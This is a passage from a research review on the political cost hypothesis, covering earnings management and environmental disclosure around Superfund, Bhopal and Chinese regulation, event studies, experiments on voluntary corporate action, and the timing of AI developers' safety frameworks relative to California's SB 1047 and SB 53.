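| Actual accruals (profit minus cash) | −60 | −6% |
| Expected accruals | −40 | −4% |
| Discretionary accruals (actual minus expected) | −20 | −2% |

With normal accruals, the company would have reported a profit of $70 million instead of $50 million. The $20 million difference may be manipulation or a legitimate expense that the formula does not account for.

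### Chemical companies and Superfund

The law that created Superfund in 1980 was a threat to chemical companies, since their industry would provide most of the money. Choi and Lai describe research by Cahan, Chavis and Elmendorf (1997), which found that chemical companies with higher political costs were more likely to use accruals that reduced their reported profit at the height of the debate in Congress.

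The companies with more at stake responded more, and they did so before the law had passed, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts. Because the comparison is within one industry, a general slump in chemicals is a less likely explanation, although a slump could still produce the pattern if it hit the most exposed companies hardest.

Johnston and Rock (2005), in *Earnings Management to Minimize Superfund Clean-up and Transaction Costs*, followed 612 companies that the EPA named as potentially responsible for Superfund sites. The study covered 1981 to 1995, when Superfund was already in force. They found robust evidence of profit-reducing accruals in the years when the EPA identified the companies. A company that looks less able to pay may hope to negotiate a smaller share of the clean-up. They found only modest evidence that the companies' incentives changed when the EPA changed its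 approach to regulation.

Because the EPA named companies in different years, a single bad year for the economy cannot easily explain the result. However, being named can create a genuine liability. If a company sets aside $20 million for a clean-up it expects to pay for later, its profit falls immediately but its cash does not. Unless the researcher removes this honest provision, it looks the same in the formula above as an attempt to appear poor.

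### What accruals reveal about motive

Even when a company is deliberately cautious, low accruals can have several causes, and the accounts do not show which one mattered. In *Accounting choice in troubled companies*, DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner studied 76 New York Stock Exchange companies with persistent losses and dividend cuts. The companies had large negative accruals in the year of the cut and the three years after it. DeAngelo and colleagues thought this probably reflected negotiations with lenders, unions, government or the companies' own managers, which can give a company reason to look poor. Of the companies studied, 87 percent took part in such negotiations.

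The estimates are also least reliable for companies with extreme results. An environmental disaster or a costly law can reduce sales and make equipment obsolete, so the events that create political pressure may also distort the estimates.

A comparison group removes some of these doubts. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* found that companies had lower discretionary accruals while under government investigation for possible breaches of competition law. The accruals of matched companies not under investigation stayed the same over those years.

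Even a well-timed fall in accruals may give investors accurate information. In *The Valuation Of Discretionary Accruals And Antitrust Merger Investigations*, Makar and Alam followed 123 companies that the American government investigated over mergers between 1973 and 1992. Discretionary accruals in the year after the initial outcome helped predict the companies' later profitability. Some managers may therefore have reported lower profit because they expected the case to be expensive. Researchers can use accruals to show that unusually low profits coincided with a political threat and were concentrated among exposed companies, but not that managers meant to influence politicians.

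### Disclosure before the Bhopal disaster

Disclosure and earnings management can be substitutes, because a company that has already reduced its political costs through disclosure has less reason to reduce them through its accounts. Suppose a law threatens a company with an expected loss of $300 million. Reporting a lower profit would cut that loss by a tenth, or $30 million, and would cost $20 million in bonuses and credibility, so the company will do it. If earlier disclosure has already reduced the expected loss to $100 million, reporting a lower profit saves only $10 million and is no longer worthwhile.

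In December 1984, a chemical leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people and injured 200,000 (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994, *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*). The disaster raised fears that congressional investigations would lead to costly new rules for the chemical industry. Patten and Trompeter (2003), in *Corporate responses to political costs*, examined how other American chemical companies reported their profits afterwards, and whether this depended on how much they had disclosed about the environment before the leak.

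The companies had significantly negative discretionary accruals. Perera and Jubb (2024), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Political Visibility and Earnings Quality*, report that companies that had made environmental disclosures before the leak lowered their profits less than the others did when regulation threatened. The substitution argument predicts this difference.

The test has the advantage that the disclosures came before the leak, so companies could not have written them in response to it. The result suggests that companies that had already disclosed felt safer when the threat arrived. Because of the same timing, it does not show that the threat of regulation makes companies disclose more.

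A company's general honesty could also explain the pattern. Kim, Park and Wier, in *Is Earnings Quality Associated with Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that socially responsible companies were less likely to manage earnings. *Environmental initiatives and earnings management* reports a similar result for companies with environmental initiatives. Managers who dislike misleading people may publish more about pollution and avoid manipulating reported profits. In that case, though, companies that disclose more should also have smaller discretionary accruals in years without a regulatory threat.

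Sun, Habbash and colleagues, in *Corporate Environmental Disclosure and Earnings Management*, found no significant association between environmental disclosure and discretionary accruals at 245 British companies in the year to March 2007. They concluded that British managers were not using disclosure to prevent political action against their companies. But the companies came from many industries and had not just suffered a shock like Bhopal. If disclosure replaces earnings management only when regulation threatens, the two should have little relationship in an ordinary year. The result is therefore weak evidence against substitution, and it does not support the idea that honest companies both disclose more and manage earnings less.

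### Political spending and disclosure

Political spending seems to accompany disclosure rather than replace it. Cho, Patten and Roberts (2006), in *Corporate Political Strategy*, studied 119 American companies in environmentally sensitive industries during the 2001–2002 election cycle. After allowing for size and industry, they found that companies with worse environmental performance spent more on politics. Companies that spent more on politics also disclosed more about the environment in their financial reports. They concluded that political spending and disclosure are complementary tactics for managing pressure from public policy.

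In economics, two activities are complements if doing more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Lobbying and disclosure may be complements, for example, if an environmental report helps a lobbyist persuade a legislator. But a positive correlation between them does not establish this, because companies with more at stake may do more of both. A company with $500 million at stake may spend heavily on lobbying and disclosure, while one with $5 million at stake spends on neither. The two activities would then be correlated across companies even if each reduced the need for the other.

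These differences in exposure make substitution harder to detect, because more exposed companies tend to disclose more, lobby more and lower their reported profits more. This makes it more striking that, in Patten and Trompeter's study, the companies that had disclosed more lowered their profits less. Both sets of findings may be right, since a report could make lobbying more effective and a low profit less necessary.

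Companies also use political spending to resist disclosure. After Bhopal, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which created the factory reports on toxic releases that Maxwell and colleagues later used. In *The Politics Of Environmental Disclosure Regulation In The Chemical And Petroleum Industries*, Cho, Chen and Roberts (2008) examined contributions from companies' political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money. Chemical and petroleum companies gave significant amounts to legislators who seemed influential in passing the law. The contributions may have affected a vote on a disclosure amendment.

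The effect on the vote is uncertain because companies tend to give money to legislators who already agree with them. The study is still a useful check on the theory of voluntary disclosure. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, firms respond to a threatened disclosure rule by publishing just enough to avoid it. The chemical and petroleum companies could also pay for influence over the rule itself, which a study of their reports alone would have missed.

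Political money can also help a company after a law has passed. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* found that politically connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties than others, although their regulated emissions were no different and the EPA investigated them as often. If contributions buy this kind of protection, a company has less need to seek it through disclosure.

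However, how much a company spends on lobbying does not show whether it supports or opposes a bill. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, in *Corporate environmental performance and lobbying*, note that companies spent more than $1 billion lobbying on climate bills and related issues between 2006 and 2009. They propose a U-shaped relationship between emissions and lobbying, with the heaviest and lightest emitters spending the most. Light emitters may want a climate law because it would cost their competitors more.

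### What polluters choose to disclose

What companies disclose also suggests why they disclose it. Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012), in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, asked why some large American companies publish how much they invest in controlling pollution. The amounts were nearly always too small to be material, so their financial importance does not explain the disclosure. Companies that disclosed the spending had worse environmental records than companies of similar size in the same industry that did not, and their records did not improve more afterwards.

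Cho and his co-authors interpreted the disclosures as a strategic response to political and regulatory concerns. Voluntary disclosure theory, which predicts that good performers disclose more, fits the results poorly. Legitimacy theory fits them as well as the political cost hypothesis does. Heavy polluters may also have more pollution-control projects to mention, but this would not explain why their performance did not improve more than that of other firms.

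More recent research suggests that poor performers choose their topics carefully. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) found that they disclosed more financially immaterial environmental information than good performers did, and less material information. The number of disclosures could therefore rise while investors and legislators learned less about the risks that matter. Such disclosure lets a company worried about regulation show concern for the environment without supplying evidence for a stricter law.

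### Recent evidence from China and Australia

In 2012, China announced a network of automatic air monitors that would send readings straight to the central government and the public. The monitors made it harder for local officials to hide pollution, so the officials had more reason to press local companies to clean up. Choi and Lai compared 759 companies in polluting industries with 1,696 others from 2009 to 2014.

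After the announcement, the polluters' discretionary accruals grew in absolute size by about 1.6 percent of assets relative to those of other companies. The whole-sample average was 7.8 percent. The polluters' likelihood of having negative discretionary accruals also rose by about 10 percentage points relative to the others. The two groups had not been diverging significantly before the announcement.

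The absolute size of profit adjustments rose by 2.6 percent of assets at larger polluters and 0.9 percent at smaller ones. This fits the idea that visible companies respond more, but the comparison counts upward and downward adjustments alike, so it does not show that larger polluters lowered their profits more. Polluters' profits also became less informative about their share returns, which Choi and Lai took as evidence against managers honestly warning investors of bad times ahead.

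Reporting lower profits can also hurt a company's standing with its customers and suppliers. This may be why polluters that depended on a few large customers, or owed more to their suppliers, showed no significant change in the size of their accruals. They may have worried more about these business partners than about officials. A later version of *E vs. G* adds that the heaviest emitters were more likely to manage profits downward, and describes accounting and pollution control as substitutes. If so, closer monitoring of pollution may lead some companies to manage their reported profits instead of reducing their pollution.

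Another Chinese law seems to have had the opposite effect on reported profits. From January 2015, companies that broke environmental rules faced uncapped daily fines, and their managers could be detained. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Reaction to Environmental Regulation*, found that polluters' discretionary accruals rose by 4.7 percent of assets in 2015 relative to other companies, which made their profits look higher. The difference was not significant in later years. Environmental disclosure did not change in 2015, but from 2016 it rose more at polluters than at other companies. The law also strengthened disclosure requirements, so some of this increase was probably compliance.

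Gao and colleagues thought that the cost of complying reduced profits and that managers hid the damage from investors. The effect was stronger at companies with poor results, which supports this explanation. Part of the rise may also be a rebound, because Gao and colleagues compared 2015 with the three years before it, when Choi and Lai found polluters reporting lower profits. Accruals tend to reverse, because a company that sets aside too much for unpaid bills in one year needs to set aside less later. If polluters stopped holding their profits down in 2015, their accruals would have risen even if they weren't trying to inflate profits.

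The Australian evidence fits the hypothesis less well. A 2007 law required heavy emitters to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the government published the figures. The threshold for a corporate group fell from 125,000 tonnes in the first reporting year to 50,000 in the third, which brought in more companies each year. Perera and Jubb found that the companies covered had smaller discretionary accruals than other companies, and smaller than their own before the law applied to them. They suggested that companies exposed as heavy emitters used more reliable accounts to protect their legitimacy.

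The reporting law imposed no cap or charge on emissions, so reporting lower profits would have done little to reduce its cost to firms. But Australian politicians were also fighting over a carbon price in those years, and heavy emitters had good reason to fear one. The political cost hypothesis would have predicted larger downward earnings adjustments from them.

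## Stock prices and experiments on whether voluntary action works

A firm may disclose to reduce its political costs and still fail to reduce them. Company records can show that exposed firms act as if disclosure protects them, but their managers can be wrong about that. Disclosure can also reduce political costs unintentionally, if a report written for investors calms legislators. To find out whether voluntary action works, some researchers have studied share prices when regulation threatened, and others have run experiments on the people who might demand a law.

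### How an event study works

An event study measures how share prices depart from their expected movement when news arrives. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it should fall as soon as they learn of a costly law, even if the company won't pay anything for years. The researcher uses ordinary trading days to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculates

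abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the company's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and b is the percentage its shares usually move when the market moves by 1 percent. Suppose two chemical companies are each worth $2 billion, and both have a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the day Congress passes a clean-up law, the market falls by 1 percent.

| | Company with full disclosure | Company with little disclosure |
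|---|---|---|
| Actual return | −2.2% | −4.2% |
| Expected return (1.2 × −1%) | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Abnormal return | −1.0% | −3.0% |
| Loss of value due to the news | $20 million | $60 million |

The method works best when the news is a surprise. If a law would cost a company $100 million and investors think it has a 60 percent chance of passing, the company's value will already have fallen by $60 million before the vote, and will fall by only another $40 million if the law passes. Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, or over several steps in a bill's progress, to capture more of the effect.

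Laws also tend to affect a whole industry on the same day. If oil prices jump that day, every chemical company's shares may fall for a reason unrelated to the law. A researcher who treats fifty chemical companies as fifty independent pieces of evidence will be too confident in the result.

### Chemical companies and the Superfund amendments

*Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation*, Blacconiere and Northcut's 1997 article, applied the method to the 1986 amendments that renewed and enlarged Superfund. For each chemical company, they used two kinds of information. One was the amount of environmental disclosure in its 10-K, the annual report that American companies file with the SEC. The other was an estimate of its Superfund costs, based on EPA data. In effect, they were asking about the signs of b and c in

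abnormal return = a + b × disclosure + c × clean-up exposure + error

Stock prices reacted more negatively for companies with greater exposure to clean-up costs, so c was negative. This is a useful check on the method because it suggests that investors were reacting to Superfund and could tell roughly who would pay. Blacconiere and Northcut found that stock prices reacted less negatively for companies with more extensive disclosure, so b was positive, though they described this as only "some evidence".

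Disclosure and estimated clean-up costs each helped explain the price reaction after controlling for the other. This makes it less likely that the companies with full disclosure simply had fewer waste sites, but they may still have had lower exposure. EPA data could link a company to a site without showing how much of the waste was its own, how much other polluters would pay or whether an insurer would cover the bill. A company that had investigated its sites and found little damage would have had more to disclose and lower expected costs.

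Another difficulty is that Congress debated the amendments for more than a year before President Reagan signed them in October 1986, so investors had already absorbed part of the news. If they followed some companies more closely than others, the stock price reactions around the final votes would partly reflect how well informed investors already were.

The Bhopal disaster of December 1984 had no such build-up. Blacconiere and Patten found that shares in chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell significantly after the leak, but fell less at companies that had previously published more about the environment. They concluded that investors took such disclosure as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulatory costs.

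A company can manage that exposure by persuading politicians to leave it alone or by installing safer equipment before a law requires it. Investors would welcome either, but only the first would show that disclosure reduces political costs. After Bhopal, investors also had reason to expect more lawsuits over accidents and higher insurance premiums throughout the industry, and companies that wrote at length about the environment may have run safer plants.

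### Protection from politicians or better information for investors?

A similar pattern appeared where disclosure could have done little to influence the outcome. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a costly federal standard limiting cotton dust in textile mills. Freedman and Stagliano (1991), in *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures*, measured how cotton textile companies' shares reacted to news that the government would enforce the standard. The shares fell, but less at companies that had published figures for the standard's likely financial impact than at those that had given other kinds of information.

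Freedman and Stagliano thought the figures had prepared the market for the ruling. Suppose two mills each face a cost of $10 million. The first publishes that figure a year ahead, and investors who see a 60 percent chance of enforcement take $6 million off its value. They take off the other $4 million after the ruling. Investors don't consider the second mill's cost until the ruling, when they take off the full $10 million. The first mill's stock falls less on the day of the ruling, but both mills lose $10 million in value. It is hard to see how a mill's annual report could have swayed the judges themselves, who were deciding what the law required of a federal agency.

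This explanation could also account for some of the Superfund result, since the amendments were long expected. It works less well for Bhopal, because nobody could have published the cost of laws that had not yet been proposed.

A decision in the industry's favour would help separate the explanations. If the court had struck down the cotton standard, the first mill would have regained $6 million and the second nothing, because investors had never marked it down. A mill that investors believed to be cleaner or better protected would instead have gained less than its competitors. Share prices on days when environmental bills failed would therefore be useful evidence, although they still would not show whether a company was cleaner or had better political protection.

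Investors may also value good environmental conduct for reasons that have little to do with politics. Flammer (2013) studied *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1980 to 2009 about American companies' environmental conduct. Share prices rose after reports of eco-friendly initiatives, such as a recycling programme, and fell after reports of harmful conduct, such as a release of hazardous waste. Because the articles appeared on many different dates, a single bad day for an industry cannot explain the results. If customers and employees prefer cleaner companies, investors may expect those companies to lose less from a scandal or a new law, even if politicians give them no special treatment.

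The comparisons between companies could also miss the main political benefit of disclosure, because voluntary action that makes a law milder usually does so for the whole industry. Suppose that disclosure by half of the chemical companies had persuaded Congress to soften the Superfund amendments, saving every company 1 percent of its value. The other half would have gained as much without disclosing, so comparing the two groups' share prices would show no effect. Such a comparison can detect only benefits specific to the companies that disclosed, such as gentler treatment by the EPA.

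These studies are good evidence that investors use environmental disclosure to judge how much regulation will cost a company, but weak evidence that disclosure lowers that cost. The Superfund amendments passed anyway, and neither the industry's taxes nor its liability for old waste depended on what a company had written in its 10-K.

### Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments

Experiments can test the political part of the argument more directly, by measuring whether people want a law less after they learn of voluntary action. The best-known ones are in an article by Malhotra and colleagues in the *American Political Science Review*. They studied what they call private regulation, or firms' voluntary efforts to restrain their own behaviour, and suspected that firms could use modest restraint to prevent stricter public regulation. This is the central claim of the preemption model of Maxwell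 and colleagues, in which firms do just enough to make campaigning for a law not worthwhile.

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on three groups that can create demand for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The issues included a ban on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, count six issues and also mention a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Some participants learned that companies had adopted a voluntary environmental programme that did less than the proposed law would. Malhotra and colleagues then compared these participants' support for the stricter government rule with that of participants who had not learned of any voluntary action.

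Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter rule. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Participants were randomly assigned to read about the voluntary programme or not, so the two groups should have been alike in their politics, knowledge and concern for the environment. This makes it much easier to attribute the difference in their answers to the programme than to attribute the results of the share-price studies to disclosure. The results for activists and officials are especially valuable because most voters never campaign for anything.

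The result on full participation could have two explanations. People may simply be responding to the larger cut in plastic. If each company that joins cuts its plastic packaging by 40 percent, the industry's total falls by 40 percent when all join but only by about 20 percent when half do. People may also want a law mainly to deal with the companies that refuse to act. In either case, a company that acts alone does little to protect itself from a law, and an industry has to solve its free-rider problem before voluntary action can do much to prevent one.

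Voluntary action also looks more solid in a survey than it usually does in politics. Participants learned about the programme from a neutral description, without an environmental group disputing it. They also gave up nothing by answering a question about a law, unlike an activist who drops a campaign or an official who shelves a proposal.

The voluntary programmes in the experiments restrained what companies did, so they left less of the problem for a law to solve. Disclosure alone would probably reduce support for a law by less, unless the law would only require disclosure. It could even increase support by showing people how much a company pollutes.

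### Attempts to repeat the result

Dana and Nadler considered whether voluntary action by companies makes people want a law less, because the companies seem to be dealing with the problem, or more, because the action draws attention to a problem that needs regulating. In two studies, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they found that a company's announcement that it is adopting a practice can increase support for a law requiring everyone to do the same. The effect depended on the participant's political orientation.

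*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) is the largest attempt to resolve the disagreement. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance matters.) The researchers ran two experiments on more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the US population, and registered their plans in advance. Unlike most earlier work, the experiments used companies' real publicity and laws that governments had proposed or adopted.

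| Voluntary action | Proposed law | Effect on support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste | Refundable deposits on plastic bottles | No significant effect |
| Walmart's efforts on neonicotinoids, with the backing of Friends of the Earth | A full ban, a lawn and garden ban, or a labelling rule | Rise of about 3 points out of 100 between groups, and about 5 when the same people answered twice |
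| Action by the whole industry, repeating Malhotra and colleagues' test | Regulation of neonicotinoids | No effect in the full sample; a fall of less than 2 points among people who passed a check that the message had registered |

Kim and colleagues designed the Walmart experiment to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views on them, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. An environmental group vouched for Walmart, and every participant read arguments against regulation, which gave people a respectable reason to oppose it. Support for regulation still rose by 3 points. That is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual answers spread around the average, so the rise was small compared with how much people already disagreed.

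The participants' other answers suggest why the total effect was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and those who thought so supported regulation more. They also thought the problem was already on its way to being solved, a belief associated with lower support. If the first belief adds 6 points and the second removes 3, support rises by 3. The sizes of these two effects are less certain than the total, because Kim and colleagues assigned the publicity at random but not the beliefs. People who favour regulation may be more likely to assume that Walmart does too.

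The Coca-Cola experiment tested whether voluntary action might also help a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to persuade voters to oppose a law. Coca-Cola had supported bottle-deposit laws in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it was in favour and others that it was against. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but they did not make its opinion of the law any more persuasive.

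The failure to replicate the original result among ordinary Americans is serious evidence against it. But the single-company experiments do not contradict Malhotra and colleagues, who found the strongest effect when a whole industry acted. After years of corporate promises in the news, participants who read nothing about voluntary action may also now assume that it is happening, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Kim and colleagues surveyed only the general public, so the results for activists and officials have not had a comparable test. They also noted that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary action helps a company lobby regulators or persuades activists to campaign for something other than a law.

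*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) supports the view that voluntary measures do little to weaken public demand for law. It reports an experiment in Switzerland shortly before a referendum on a climate law. People who had the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund were no less likely to support the law, and if anything were slightly more likely to. A repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results. One measure was political donations, which are harder to dismiss as insincere than survey answers. However, the voluntary action was the participants' own investment rather than an industry's restraint, so the experiment is only indirect evidence on whether firms can prevent a law.

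News about companies, whether good or bad, may have little effect on demand for regulation. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters and showed some of them accusations that companies had exaggerated their environmental efforts. The accusations lowered voters' faith in self-regulation but changed their policy preferences only modestly. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, fear of punishment after exposure discourages companies from reporting selectively. Kolcava's result suggests that little of that punishment will come from voters demanding stricter laws, so most of it would have to come from activists, customers and courts.

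### How legislators respond

Voters matter to a firm mostly because legislators listen to them, but voluntary action could affect legislators even if it doesn't change voters' minds. A legislator who expects customers to pressure companies into changing may expect less credit for a bill.

Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, tested this idea on American state legislators in the summer of 2016. They emailed 7,338 addresses and received 663 responses (9 percent). Each respondent read a message from an imaginary constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. One version mentioned a campaign urging people to contact their representatives, another mentioned a campaign urging them to boycott businesses, and a third mentioned neither.

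| Chance that an average respondent would | Message about contacting representatives | Message about boycotts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect voters to give the legislature a fair amount of credit or more | 89% | 73% |
| Expect interest groups to get that much credit | 54% | 73% |
| Be somewhat or very likely to sponsor a bill | 20% | 15% |

The boycott message clearly reduced the credit that legislators expected. The difference in sponsorship is less certain, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in eight. Legislators were also more willing to sponsor a bill after either message than after the one that mentioned neither tactic. Druckman and Valdes suggest that some legislators may want to act before businesses settle the matter without them. If so, voluntary action could occasionally lead to a law sooner.

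The companies in this experiment had not yet acted, and a wage campaign differs in many ways from an environmental one. The experiment is more useful for showing why a legislator might lose interest in a problem that voters still care about. To test the preemption model properly, researchers would have to tell legislators that an industry had already acted and see whether they sponsored fewer bills.

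### Public opinion on AI companies' commitments

Researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent experiment on voluntary commitments by AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between imaginary policies whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature mattered to them. On average, respondents preferred government to private authority over AI, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

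The survey also found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, although people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. This resembles the Coca-Cola result, in which pledges improved the company's image without changing views of the law. If the same holds for AI, a company could win the public's trust by publishing its safety practices and still face the same demand for rules. But the survey findings are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if trust rose.

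The results of an American poll are consistent with this. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Respondents also chose government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. They came from an online panel that people choose to join, and the institute presented most options alongside the strongest objection to each.

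The poll shows that voluntary commitments have not eliminated the demand for regulation, but it does not show whether they have reduced it. If 75 percent of voters would have preferred required review had AI companies promised nothing, the actual figure of 65 percent would be a considerable success for the companies. Only an experiment that tells some people about the commitments and not others could measure that difference.

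AI companies' commitments are also less complete than the industry-wide action that had the strongest effect in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. The average was only 17 percent for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not disclose, but voters and legislators could not have known about it.

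## What AI developers published around SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, targeted frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 1047 passed both houses in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 became law a year later. Both bills called for safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Many developers published such frameworks before any American law required them to. If the political cost hypothesis explains this, they should have published when a bill was most threatening, and the developers with the most to lose should have published the most.

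### What the bills required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to get an independent audit every year from 2026, and made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

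SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They can decide what safety measures the framework contains. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

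A voluntary pledge covered many of the same topics. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

| | Seoul pledge | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sign | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
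| Safety framework | Publish one | Write one before training and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | Promise to withhold a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside checks | Explain what role outsiders play, if any | Yearly independent audit | Describe the approach to using outside assessors |
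| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 1047 could also have kept a finished model off the market. Because it threatened developers with a much larger loss, it should have prompted more voluntary disclosure than SB 53 if political costs drive such disclosure.

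### When developers published their frameworks

| Date | Bills and summits | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | | Anthropic's first |
| 18 December 2023 | | OpenAI's first |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 17 May 2024 | | Google DeepMind's first |
| 21 May 2024 | California Senate passes SB 1047; companies sign the Seoul pledge | |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Both houses pass the final version of SB 1047 | |
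| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 3–4 February 2025 | The Paris summit is a week away | Meta's first; Google DeepMind's update |
| March 2025 | | Twelve developers have now published, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI |
| April–May 2025 | | New versions from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener expands SB 53 to require frameworks | |
| July–September 2025 | SB 53 goes through its final amendments and votes | New versions from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind |
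| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Publication becomes compulsory for large frontier developers |

SB 1047 cannot explain the two earliest frameworks. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy more than four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework seven weeks before. Pressure from Britain may have played a part, since its government was asking companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it had published its own because it considered them essential to managing the risks and wanted every frontier developer to adopt one.

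Among the largest developers, only Google DeepMind published its first framework while SB 1047 was before the legislature. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on 17 May 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reports that the California Senate passed the bill four days later, the same day companies signed the Seoul pledge. The dates alone therefore cannot separate the bill's influence from the pledge's. One observer, in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped the document was so short because the company had rushed to publish it before Seoul. This was only a guess, but it shows that people in the field had Seoul in mind rather than the bill.

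Most of the other frameworks appeared later. In August 2024, when SB 1047 was close to its final votes, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared only three and mentioned a fourth, from the start-up Magic, in a footnote. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. Meta (2025) said its framework was in line with its commitment at Seoul. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind's update came out a week before the Paris summit.

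The frameworks' publication dates cluster much more around the pledge's deadline than around SB 1047. Publication sped up after the veto, when it should have slowed if the bill had been the main cause. The deadline also explains why Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada published, though none was an obvious target for a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train.

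Some companies signed the pledge but did not publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not. By METR's count, seven of the nine American companies that signed in May 2024 eventually published one (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), while IBM and Inflection AI did not. Only three of the seven foreign signatories did. The political cost hypothesis can explain this difference, because American companies were more exposed to American politics. But the seven American companies that published frameworks also trained many of the most capable models, so they had more risks to write about.

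Developers could reasonably have expected another bill after the veto. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he appointed a group of experts to advise on new rules. The rise in disclosure after the veto is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it would be if the threat of regulation had ended, although a vague promise of future rules was surely less threatening than a bill awaiting the governor's signature.

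The Seoul pledge may itself have been a response to political pressure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, says the pledge's light demands probably reflect negotiations with companies in the weeks before the summit. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms join such agreements to avoid possible legislation. By May 2024 the European Union was about to adopt its AI Act, and several governments were considering rules. The companies may have signed partly to show that they could manage without legislation, but the timing does not establish that they did.

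The timing of the 2025 revisions fits SB 53 a little better. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, dates new versions from Meta to 14 July, xAI to 20 August and Google DeepMind to 22 September, all after Wiener expanded the bill. But OpenAI and Anthropic had revised theirs in April and May, when SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Developers were also deciding that summer how to respond to the EU's new Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to producing a similar framework. The number of new versions is also a poor measure of transparency, because a new version may disclose more or less than the old one.

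### How developers lobbied

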